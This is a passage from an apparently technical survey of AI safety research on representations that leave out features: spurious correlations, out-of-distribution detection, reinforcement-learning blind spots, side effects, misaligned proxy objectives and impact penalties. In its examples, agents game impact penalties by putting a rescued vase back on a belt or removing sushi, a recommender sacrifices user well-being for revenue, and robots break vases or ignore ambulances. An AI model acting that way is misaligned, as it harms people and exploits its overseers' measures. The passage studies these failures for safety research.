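Later work finds faults in the invariance penalty. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that the penalty can leave a shortcut in place when the training environments are too similar. *DivIL* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which a strong penalty also removes useful stable features. Measuring how much information a feature carries about the label doesn't settle whether to keep it, either. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that in a set of emotional speech recordings, superficial visual features carried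 about as much information about the label as facial expressions.

### Why a new last layer works

Retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the new data seem as skewed as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that ordinary training collapses each class's features into a single point dominated by the common groups, and that fresh data reverse this. Their measurements did not support this explanation, since the features had not collapsed by the time training normally stops.

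They then varied the balance of both datasets, from rare groups 5% as large as the common ones to groups of equal size. Retraining produced significant gains only when the second dataset was better balanced than the first. Methods that appeared to work without group labels had been improving the balance indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to pictures the first network got wrong. So the representation supplies the bird's features, but the data has to provide the evidence that the bird matters more than the background. For a vase that the labels never mention, someone would have to add labels that depend on it as well as balance the pictures.

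Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, get part of the gain without group labels. They show that a standard linear probe has a simplicity bias of its own. For a given effect on the output, the penalty on a feature's weight is inversely proportional to the feature's variance, so the probe favors high-variance features. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the representation so that every direction has the same variance. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points, but made no significant difference on a task of judging whether two sentences contradict each other. The method assumes that the high-variance features are the misleading ones, and the shortcut in the sentence task, negation words, may not have been a simple feature.

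A probe can therefore miss a feature in the minority groups because the probe itself has learned the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same bias in whole networks. In its simplified model of training, the network learns the spurious feature faster than the real one early on, and the spurious feature's influence then persists.

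### Unused evidence in vision-language models

Large models that answer questions about pictures also leave available information unused. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three such models on twelve benchmarks. Probes could read the visual evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers, but this evidence had little effect on the output until the last few layers. When the researchers swapped internal states between inputs, only swaps in the late layers changed the answer. They also blurred the pictures step by step. A substantial share of answers stayed the same through the heaviest blur and still counted as correct, so the models had not needed the visual detail that those questions were meant to test.

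An earlier study, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), uses probes at every layer to separate "perceptual" failures, where the image encoder never represents a data point's position, from "extraction" failures, where the language model doesn't extract that position from the encoder's output. This resembles the distinction between erased and unused variables, but a failed probe can't prove that a variable was erased.

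*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) finds signs of loss in the encoder as well. It probed the image encoders of six models on 83 pictures that barely affected one of the models. The probes scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on a matched set of pictures that did affect that model, and lower on the 83. Some visual detail may therefore have been missing, or at least harder to read, before the language model received anything.

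## Image classifiers that fail to notice a change of domain

A probe can find an ignored variable only if someone has labelled examples of it, and nobody has those for a change that hasn't happened yet. A system might still detect that an input differs in kind from its training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection, and then stop or call a person. If this worked on compressed representations, a system could ignore most of the world and still detect when its outputs may be unreliable.

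A detector scores how unusual each input is and flags those above a threshold. A common score is softmax confidence, the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. Low confidence counts as unusual. Other scores measure how far an input's representation lies from those of the training images. FPR@95 is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. To compute it, engineers set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of the foreign inputs, then calculate the share of ordinary inputs it also flags, though some papers swap the two groups. Random guessing gives 95% and a perfect detector gives 0%. AUROC is the chance that a random foreign input gets a more unusual score than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%.

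### A feature that every training image shares

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) explains why detection may fail when all the training images belong to one domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. The classifier has to tell one kind of tissue from another, and recording that an image is a slide doesn't help because every training image is one.

In their notation, an image x consists of domain features x_d, which mark it as a slide, and class features x_y, which show the tissue. The label is y and the representation is z. Their theorem covers every z that is sufficient for y and minimises the information bottleneck loss, I(x;z) − β I(z;y). Any such z has I(x_d;z) = 0, which they call domain feature collapse. The theorem assumes that:

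- all training images come from one domain;
- the domain features are independent of the class features;
- the class features determine the label;
- the image determines its code, with no added noise;
- training finds an exact minimum of the loss.

The proof compares sufficient codes by their entropy. Without noise, I(x;z) equals H(z), and every sufficient code has the same I(z;y), so the one with the smallest entropy has the lowest loss. That entropy can't be below I(z;y), and a code that records only the label reaches this limit. The label determines any code that reaches it. Since the class features determine the label, such a code depends only on the class features, which are independent of the domain features, so the code is also independent of the domain features.

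The minimal code also leaves out ordinary nuisances, such as a dark stain that appears on half the slides whatever the tissue.

Real training may compress only partly. For that case, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which relates errors to bits of information and also applied to the bird probes. If half the inputs come from a foreign domain, and z holds only 0.2 bits about whether an input is foreign, any detector that works from z is wrong at least 24% of the time.

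### Digits among the tissue slides

Yang and colleagues tested classifiers on 11 narrow datasets, including colon slides, satellite photographs, playing cards and yoga poses. For each dataset, they held back a random third of the classes to serve as new classes within the domain, trained a classifier on the rest, and repeated this with five random choices. Images from other domains included handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

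The table gives FPR@95 averaged over ten of the datasets. The first row uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, with frozen weights. The next three use a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on each dataset. The last two add a filter to that network.

| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen encoder, distance to nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
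| Fine-tuned, softmax confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned, distance to nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| Filter, then Mahalanobis distance | 60.0% | 11.8% |

The paper's abstract gives an FPR@95 of 53% for handwritten digits shown to models trained on medical images, but the detailed results give 38.2% for digits, using softmax confidence on networks trained on colon slides, and 53.0% as the average over eight foreign datasets. Even 38.2% is poor, since digits look nothing like tissue. The same detector's rate was 96.1% on textures, slightly worse than guessing, but only 3.3% on chest X-rays. So closeness to the training domain doesn't fully explain how hard a foreign domain is to detect.

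These networks still kept some domain information, though. Applying Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction in the representation by how much ordinary images vary along it, to the same fine-tuned networks cut the rate on other domains to 16.2%. On an equal mix of ordinary and foreign images, this detector would miss 5% of the foreign ones and wrongly flag 16.2% of the ordinary ones, an error rate of 10.6%. By Fano's inequality, the representation must then hold, on average, at least 0.51 bits of the one bit needed to tell the two groups apart. The softmax result alone would guarantee only 0.24 bits. A failed detector, like a failed probe, doesn't limit how much information a network could have kept, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the information to be zero.

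Some of the surviving information may come from pretraining. A ResNet trained from scratch had a rate of 34.7% on other domains with Mahalanobis distance, but it also had a different training objective.

### Screening in a broad representation

The frozen encoder and the fine-tuned network have opposite weaknesses, so Yang and colleagues use both. Their filter passes each image through frozen DINOv2 and measures its distance to its nearest neighbours among the training images. It rejects the image if this distance exceeds a limit that 99% of the training images fall within. The fine-tuned network then classifies the remaining images and runs its own detector for new classes.

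With nearest-neighbour distance in the second stage, the filter cut the rate on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and left the rate on new classes almost unchanged. The improvement might come from similar foreign images in DINOv2's own training data. Yang and colleagues therefore included chest X-rays, a domain they expected to be unfamiliar to the encoder, and it separated them from colon slides with a rate of 0.1%.

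The filter did badly on the eleventh dataset, of rocks, where the rate fell only from 61.8% to 52.5%. Unusual training pictures, including one of a marble worktop, pushed the limit so high that many foreign images passed. Lowering the cutoff from 99% to 98% of training images brought the rate down to 27.9%, but a stricter filter also rejects more ordinary images. The filter doesn't help with new classes within the domain, where the result is still poor, at about 64%. It also adds a second network that keeps far more information than the task needs, so the whole system loses much of the saving from compression.

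### Novelty that only the labels define

The frozen encoder's 79.7% on new classes fits an earlier result about networks trained without labels. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove nearly the same theorem with the roles reversed. These networks learn from a substitute task, such as recognising two altered copies of the same picture. If the features that solve this task are independent of the features that define the labels, a minimal sufficient representation holds no information about the labels, which they call label blindness.

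Their clearest example is a dataset of faces labelled by expression. The detector has to flag expressions that were missing from training, but a network can match two copies of a face without using the expression. When the researchers mapped which parts of a face affected such a network's output, the eyebrows and mouth had little influence. They held out a quarter of the classes in this dataset and in two others, one of car models and one of dishes, and measured detection by AUROC.

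| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier trained with labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| Matching altered copies | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Predicting how far a picture was rotated | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Repainting hidden parts of the picture | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| Image-and-text model | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

Most of the methods trained without labels performed close to chance. The image-and-text model did well on cars, probably because the captions it learned from often named the make and model. Captions containing "angry" helped less with faces, since some described things like an angry fist. Labels helped, but the labelled classifier's FPR@95 on faces was still 88.2%.

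Methods that use no labels do work when the foreign images look different as a whole. Copy-matching networks scored well on images from distant domains, and reasonably well on standard collections whose classes look less alike. Label blindness may not matter to someone who expects only that kind of novelty.

### Whether the collapse is inevitable

Yang, Kar and colleagues' theorem doesn't prove their claim that training a classifier on one domain inevitably causes domain feature collapse. The theorem measures information only over the training images, which are all slides. An encoder could give each slide the code for its tissue and give everything else a special code meaning "not a slide". This encoder would detect a change of domain perfectly, and it would still be an exact minimum of the loss, because the special code never occurs in training and so adds nothing to H(z).

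Exact minimisation thus removes differences among slides that are irrelevant to the label, such as the stain, but it does not determine how the encoder treats images that are not slides. As with the vase, training does not reward the network for keeping the information people would want it to keep. The label-blindness theorem likewise does not rule out an encoder that reserves a code for expressions absent from its training data. The near-chance scores on faces suggest that real networks seldom learn to do this on their own.

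Both theorems also concern exact minimisers, and researchers dispute whether ordinary training moves networks towards them. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that networks first fit their data and then go through a long compression phase, in which hidden layers lose information about the input. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduced this phase and traced it mainly to the type of artificial neuron. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh units, whose output flattens out near −1 and 1, and had measured information by sorting these outputs into 30 bins. As the weights grow, almost every output lands in one of the two end bins, and the measured information falls towards one bit.

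ReLU units, the more usual choice, have no upper limit on their output, and Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks that used them. They also point out that a network without noise generally has infinite mutual information between its input and a continuous hidden layer, so any finite figure depends on the bins or noise that the researcher adds. Some networks that did not compress still performed well on new data.

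Later studies disagree about whether networks compress information during training. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports compression using a different way of estimating information, while *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh units. *To Compress or Not to Compress* calls the results for labelled training inconsistent. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a review that suggests compression is more likely absent, and a study that found it consistently only in the output layer.

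Saxe and colleagues addressed the question of ignored variables more directly by training a linear network on 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the answer. The network's total information about its input never went through a compression phase. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the relevant ones grew. So a network can lose irrelevant information without compressing overall. But those 70 inputs varied at random, and relying on them caused errors that training could correct. A feature that every training image shares causes no such errors, so ordinary training may do much less to remove it.

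### Present in the representation but too faint to notice

A detector can also miss a change that the representation records clearly. Retraining a last layer works because labelled examples show which direction in the representation matters. A detector that has seen only ordinary images has to add up deviations in every direction. Write y_i for an input's deviation from the training average along direction i, and λ_i for the variance of ordinary inputs along it. The squared distances are

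Euclidean: Σ y_i²

Mahalanobis: Σ y_i² / λ_i.

Euclidean distance depends mostly on the directions in which ordinary images vary a lot, so it may miss evidence of a new domain that lies in other directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, took a network trained on ten classes of everyday photographs and sorted the 512 directions of its last hidden layer by variance. The first nine were enough to classify the photographs with 94.1% accuracy, as good as all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But the 503 low-variance directions were better for telling house numbers from the photographs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.1% on those directions and 88.1% on the first nine, while Euclidean distance over the whole layer scored 89.3%. The network had kept a good deal of information that hardly helped it classify but did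 help detect the new domain.

Rescaling doesn't always make the evidence visible, however. Suppose 512 features vary independently along bell curves, and a change of domain shifts one of them by five standard deviations. A probe trained on labelled examples to read only this feature separates the domains almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 99.9%. But the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary input averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32, and the shift adds only 25 on average, so the detector that uses this distance has an AUROC of about 70%.

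Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found gaps of this kind in 19 tests on images, documents and text. A linear reader trained with labels scored between 87% and 100%, and none of the detectors without labels closed the gap. When the novel class was messages from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the reader scored 88.2% and the detectors between 51% and 60%. Other gaps were small, such as the one for office memos, where the reader scored 98.5% and the best of three detectors 93.7%. One of these detectors had first scored an AUROC of 32.6% on the memos, far below chance, because the supposedly novel memos had been in the training data. After removing them and retraining, Balachandran measured 91.1%, so some reported failures may be mistakes in the test.

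Information can also be missing from the representation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%, where 50% is chance. In larger networks trained on ImageNet, even a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups could not fully separate the hardest images from outside the training distribution from those inside it.

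Much of the remaining error in those larger networks came from irrelevant directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best distinguished a given foreign dataset, Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer would need to know in advance what kind of change to expect.

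## Robots and planners whose state omits a feature people care about

A person watching an agent can often spot a change that the agent's own representation doesn't record. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. Near an ambulance on a real road, it keeps driving when it should pull over. Its state, the set of features it bases its actions on, doesn't include ambulances, so neither the car nor any detector that reads only this state can distinguish a road with an ambulance from the same road without one.

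### One state for two situations

Let s be a state as the agent represents it, and let x be any of the real states that look like s to the agent. The agent follows the same policy, π(s), in all of them. Let A(x, a) equal 1 if an overseer finds action a unacceptable in x, and 0 otherwise. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call s a blind spot if

A(x, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real state x that looks like s.

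An overseer therefore needs only one "unacceptable" label to prove that s is a blind spot, but can't rule it out with any number of "acceptable" labels, because the next real state behind s may contain an ambulance. If 1% of the real states behind s contain an ambulance, an overseer who judges 100 of them at random has a 37% chance of never seeing one.

Retraining the policy on the same states doesn't help. If the car learns to pull over in s, it will also stop on roads without an ambulance, and if it learns to drive on, it will get in the way of ambulances. The blind delivery robot with the corrected reward had the same choice between needless detours and broken vases. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave the policy unchanged and train a second model to estimate how likely each state is to be a blind spot. When the estimate passes a threshold, the agent asks the overseer what to do.

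### Learning when to ask

The second model learns from corrections or demonstrations. With corrections, the agent acts and the overseer interrupts whenever an action is unacceptable. With demonstrations, the overseer performs the task and the agent notes every state where it would have acted differently. Demonstrations are probably easier to collect but noisier, because two different actions can both be acceptable.

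A statistical procedure then estimates how common blind spots are and how often a blind spot still gets an "acceptable" label. Suppose 20% of states are blind spots, and each gets an "acceptable" label 90% of the time. Ten "acceptable" labels in a row lower the probability that a state is a blind spot from 20% to 8%, and thirty lower it to about 1%. Finally, a classifier extends the estimates to states that the overseer never judged.

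Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple games, using a program trained in the altered game as the overseer. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the altered version, some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly under a bad fruit. The agent can't tell good fruit from bad. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and has learned to fly high before swooping down to low ones. The altered version adds copper pipes, where the agent loses 100 points for flying high, but it can't see what a pipe is made of.

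The FlappyBird results below compare a strict overseer, who accepts only the best action, with a lenient one, who objects only to roughly the worst 30% of possible mistakes. "Reviewed" means the overseer also judged the agent's own choice wherever it differed from the demonstration.

| Blind-spot model learned from | Reward, strict | Asked, strict | Reward, lenient | Asked, lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
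| No model, never asks | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| No model, always asks | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |

With a lenient overseer and a model learned from corrections, the agent asked 14% of the time and closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. It still lost 125 points, so it must have missed some costly blind spots or learned to recognise them too late. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that a lower threshold would prevent more errors but lead to more questions.

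With the lenient overseer, reviewed demonstrations did worse than no model at all. Near a copper pipe, a skilled demonstrator flies low from the start. The overseer judged the agent's different choices in those early states acceptable, so the agent didn't ask. It then flew high, into states that no demonstration had covered. Corrections cover such states better because the agent's own policy leads into them.

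The same problem appears in Catcher. Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that are flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1. On states the lenient overseer had never judged, classifiers trained on corrections scored 0.52 and those trained on reviewed demonstrations scored 0.15. Those trained on judgements of randomly chosen states scored 0.70, but a person overseeing a real robot can't easily judge states at random.

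The method assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent can perceive. An agent that can't recognise an ambulance, for example, might still register a large vehicle of an unusual colour. In the tests, the agent had such a clue because it could see where the fruit was, and bad fruit fell only on the right. In the delivery robot's corridor, vases appear independently of the parcel's address, so every state is a blind spot. A robot using a map of blind spots would therefore either always ask or never ask.

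Asking selectively is worthwhile when the vase's presence correlates with the robot's destination. Suppose a vase blocks the short route in 18% of deliveries to the left room and 2% of those to the right, and each question carries a penalty of 0.05. The average loss per delivery is 0.1 if the robot never asks, 0.07 if it always asks, and 0.053 if it asks only on the way to the left room. The method also needs an overseer who can see the vase.

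### When the state holds only the task

Side effects need not affect the agent's own reward, as bad fruit and copper pipes do in the altered games. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* gives the example of a self-driving car that obeys the traffic rules but splashes pedestrians because it doesn't slow down for puddles. If the car's objective is to minimize travel time, driving fast through puddles is optimal. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider incomplete models inevitable because nobody can model the open world precisely.

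The earlier article distinguishes observing an effect from recognising it as bad. A robot may detect a scratch it left on a wall but have no reason to avoid making another. The scratch is then an unused variable, and feedback from a person can supply a reason. Feedback may also work when the robot can't detect the damage, as long as it can detect what triggers it. For example, a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it needs to detect the rug, but not necessarily the dirt.

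One remedy is to learn a penalty from feedback and minimise it without giving up more than a fixed amount of task reward, called the slack. How much slack an agent needs depends on what it can see. If a vase is in the way on 10% of deliveries, a delivery robot that can see it detours only when necessary, and can avoid every vase with an average slack of 0.02. A blind robot has to detour every time, which takes a slack of 0.2. With only 0.02, it can detour on one delivery in ten, but it can't tell which deliveries have vases, so breakage falls only from 10% of deliveries to 9%.

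In another remedy, the agent treats every feature of uncertain importance as locked. If it can't finish its task without changing a locked feature, it asks a person which ones it may change. But the agent can't lock a feature that is missing from its state, and an impact measure computed from that state can't count the feature either.

Changing the environment avoids the problem. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) criticises earlier methods for assuming that the agent's state already has every feature needed to learn to avoid side effects. In environment shaping, the agent optimises its task, unaware of its side effects, and a person makes small changes to its surroundings to prevent them. For example, if someone moved the vase out of the short corridor, the blind robot would cause no damage and need no detours. This only works where people can rearrange the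 surroundings and know what the agent is likely to damage. It also suits agents whose policies change little, since an updated policy may cause damage somewhere else.

### The truck that leaks oil

If the state includes the right variables, a planner can avoid some side effects that its goal doesn't rule out. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, shows this with a robot truck on a small grid. The truck has to reach a factory, but it leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares.

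The planner describes the world as a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether a given square has oil on it. Each action changes some of these facts. Klassen and colleagues compared an ordinary plan with two plans designed to limit side effects.

| Plan | Facts changed beyond the goal | Animal goals blocked | Planning time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 17 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| Changes as few facts as possible | 13 | 3 of 3 | 20.2 seconds |
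| Blocks as few animal goals as possible | | 1 of 3 | 38.0 seconds |

Changing fewer facts didn't help the animals, because a clean square on the raccoon's path counts the same as any other. To protect the animals' goals, the planner first finds a way for the truck to reach the factory. It saves the resulting state, tries to reach each animal's goal from there, and adds a penalty for every goal it can't reach. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty is the one that blocks the fewest goals. In one such plan, the truck cleans the squares the beaver needs to reach the tree, the raccoon can still get to the fountain by a different route, and only the wood is out of reach.

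This works because the model has a variable for oil and a rule that oil stops animals. Without the variable, the animals would appear able to walk anywhere after the truck had passed. No route would appear to block any goals, so the planner would have no reason to clean anything. With the variable but without the rule, the planner could try to leave less oil but couldn't work out which squares mattered. Klassen and colleagues list as a limit of their approach that it needs a representation rich enough to show, for instance, whether a vase is broken. It also needs a list of the goals to protect, which they wrote by hand.

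Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect this problem to grow as planners learn their models from data. Engineers who build a model by hand usually write the goal alongside it and have to think about which changes matter. Someone who uses a learned model may not know which variables it has or exactly what they refer to. If the model has no variable for some kind of damage, the user can't directly specify in the goal that the planner should avoid it, even if they foresee it.

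But a learned model can also have many more variables than an engineer would write down, including some for damage that the user never thought of. Klassen and colleagues therefore call for learning more of an action's effects than the objective requires, which is the opposite of task-relative compression. They also mention a method in which the planner offers several different plans and a person picks one. A person who knows that the truck leaks could choose a harmless route even if the model has no variable for oil, but people can't always put in the effort to choose.

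### Attributes that compete for the same resources

The truck blocks the animals only because oil happens to drip on their paths. An agent can do more systematic harm if damaging something people value frees up resources for its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that in such cases, optimising an incomplete objective can drive the attributes it omits to their lowest possible level.

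In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise forever. This limit is a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 on the world's state s, where C also rises with every attribute. The robot maximises a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes. If the world settles at a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lower bound. Otherwise the robot could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

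The final state need not be bad, because the included attributes may be worth more than the omitted ones. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation does arbitrarily large harm. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but the system optimises only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and no value can go below zero. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1 and diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources, utility can rise to 20, with all four values at 5. But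 the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which lowers total utility to about 14.1.

These theorems are about reward, and the proof compares two states' proxy scores without depending on what the robot perceives. A recommender that could measure well-being perfectly would still sacrifice it for revenue if its reward omitted well-being, just as the delivery robot that sees the vase still drives through it when its reward omits vases.

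Perception still affects whether the theorems apply and which remedies can work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot's proxy score eventually reaches its maximum or gets arbitrarily close to it. A robot that lacks the information needed to score that high may fall short and do less damage. For example, if lonely users click most on harmful posts, a recommender that can detect loneliness could exploit it more thoroughly than one that can't. But being unable to detect an attribute offers little protection, because a system can learn which posts get clicks without measuring how they affect people.

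One remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in a suitable proxy then also raises utility, even though the proxy is still incomplete. But a robot can't deliberately hold well-being constant unless it can detect changes in well-being, or someone restricts its actions so that they can't affect it. The remedy can also prevent improvement. In the example above, holding diversity and well-being at 7 each uses 98 of the 100 units, so revenue and engagement can't increase, and utility stays at 16 instead of reaching 20.

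In the other remedy, a person updates the objective as the world changes, naming the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. At the start these are revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5, the person should stop the system. If revenue and engagement overshoot to 6, the person should name diversity and well-being instead. The proof requires that the robot waste no resources and change the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. An encoder trained only on the first objective could interfere with these updates, because it may have erased the attributes that the person names next.

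### Enough for the task and enough for safety

In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a state that is sufficient for a task from one that is sufficient for safety. Two histories may lead to the same predicted rewards but differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action. The delivery robot's one-bit code is sufficient only for the task, and Wang and colleagues warn that the same may be true of models like MuZero's.

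The survey also warns that a feature shown to be irrelevant to reward may still matter for safety. The studies it reviews on visual distractions mainly measured task performance and don't establish which parts of a representation record physical hazards. To check whether the state records hazards, the survey suggests probing the state, measuring how many hazards it retains, and intervening on it.

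It traces each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. If the state has lost an obstacle, the failure is in perception, even if the crash comes later. The oil truck without an oil variable is an example. If the model predicts the crash correctly but the objective doesn't penalize it, the failure is in evaluation, as with the recommender that has a perfect measure of well-being.

An obvious response is to train the representation to predict harm as well as reward. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, do this by adding a safety cost to the world-model agent DreamerV3. For each moment, the model's code z has to predict the camera image, the reward and the cost, with equal weights:

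loss = −ln P(image | z) − ln P(reward | z) − ln P(cost | z) + terms that keep z predictable.

The agent then maximises reward while keeping total cost below a limit. One version simulates about 500 15-step action sequences and chooses the most rewarding among those whose predicted cost is low enough. Another trains a policy inside the model with a penalty on cost that grows while costs stay above the limit.

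On five simulated robot tasks with camera input, the trained-policy version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent with a world model, and had 94.3% lower costs. Huang and colleagues also tested SafeDreamer on CarRacing, the game that the ten-patch agent played, with a cost of 1 for every step in which a wheel skidded. It avoided nearly all the skidding, with an average cost of 0.04 compared with 580 for ordinary DreamerV3, and scored less than 2% lower (763 compared with 775). In a harder racing simulation with barriers, the cost fell from 56.4 to 0.43, but so did the reward, from 32.2 to 25.3.

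Because SafeDreamer changes both what the code has to predict and what the agent tries to achieve, comparing it with DreamerV3 doesn't show how much the representation improved. DreamerV3 already reconstructs the image, so it may well have represented the barriers but had no reason to avoid them. Huang and colleagues report that the image-reconstruction loss and the size of the code greatly affect how far the agent can reduce costs. So predicting reward and cost alone may not be enough, even to avoid the hazards that the cost covers.

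Designers also have to decide in advance what counts as a cost. In the robot tasks, the list includes entering marked danger zones, touching pillars, touching or moving vases, and touching moving objects called gremlins. A robot trained on this list is penalized for disturbing a vase but not a rug. If its encoder learned only from reward and cost, without the image, it could leave the rug out of the state, just as the delivery robot's encoder left out the vase. In a driving test, hitting an obstacle, hitting another vehicle and leaving the road all cost 1, so the encoder doesn't learn from the cost to tell a minor collision from a deadly one. A simulator can report every contact with a vase, but a real robot needs a sensor or a person to detect the contact and supply the cost signal.

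Some harms come from changes to what people know or believe, which a physical description of the scene leaves out. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) study these changes in *Epistemic Side Effects*. In one of their tests, a robot crosses a kitchen where a sign warns of a wet floor. Taking the shortest path knocks the sign over, and the next person to come in slips and loses 10 points. The robot saw the whole kitchen, and one version of it counted the person's losses as its own. That version still knocked over the sign, because it assumed that the person could see the wet floor too. Only a robot that took into account what the person had and hadn't seen went around the sign, which lowered its score by 2 points.

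## Impact penalties computed from a learned representation

SafeDreamer requires its designers to decide in advance what counts as a cost. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) argues that a list of things to avoid keeps growing as a system becomes able to affect more of the world. Someone who asks a powerful system to cure cancer must add that it must not kill anyone, then that it must not imprison people or make them unhappy. An impact measure replaces the list with a general penalty for changing things. The designer specifies only the task and relies on the penalty to protect everything else. But the agent has to compute the penalty from some description of the world, and if that description leaves out the vase, the penalty may leave it out too.

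### Reward minus a penalty for change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step t, the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where r is the task reward, s_{t+1} is the state that follows, s′_{t+1} is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the deviation between the two, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot will walk around a vase, because breaking it saves only a little time. It will still break eggs for an omelette, because the reward is large and there is no other way to earn it.

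The baseline should separate the agent's effects from other changes. Using the starting state as the baseline does this badly. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, and agents with this baseline often took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Another option is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break. Many agents with the never-acted baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase is broken in the baseline state.

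The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. To include delayed damage, Krakovna and colleagues compare how the two states would develop with no further action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline, although the baseline can miss side effects. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

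### Three measures of deviation

Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that no system could gain great power without disturbing some of them. Let X be the event that someone turns the system on, ¬X the event that it stays off, and V_w the values of all these variables in world w. One version of their penalty is

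max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |.

The system doesn't have to measure the variables precisely, but it needs a model of how its actions affect them.

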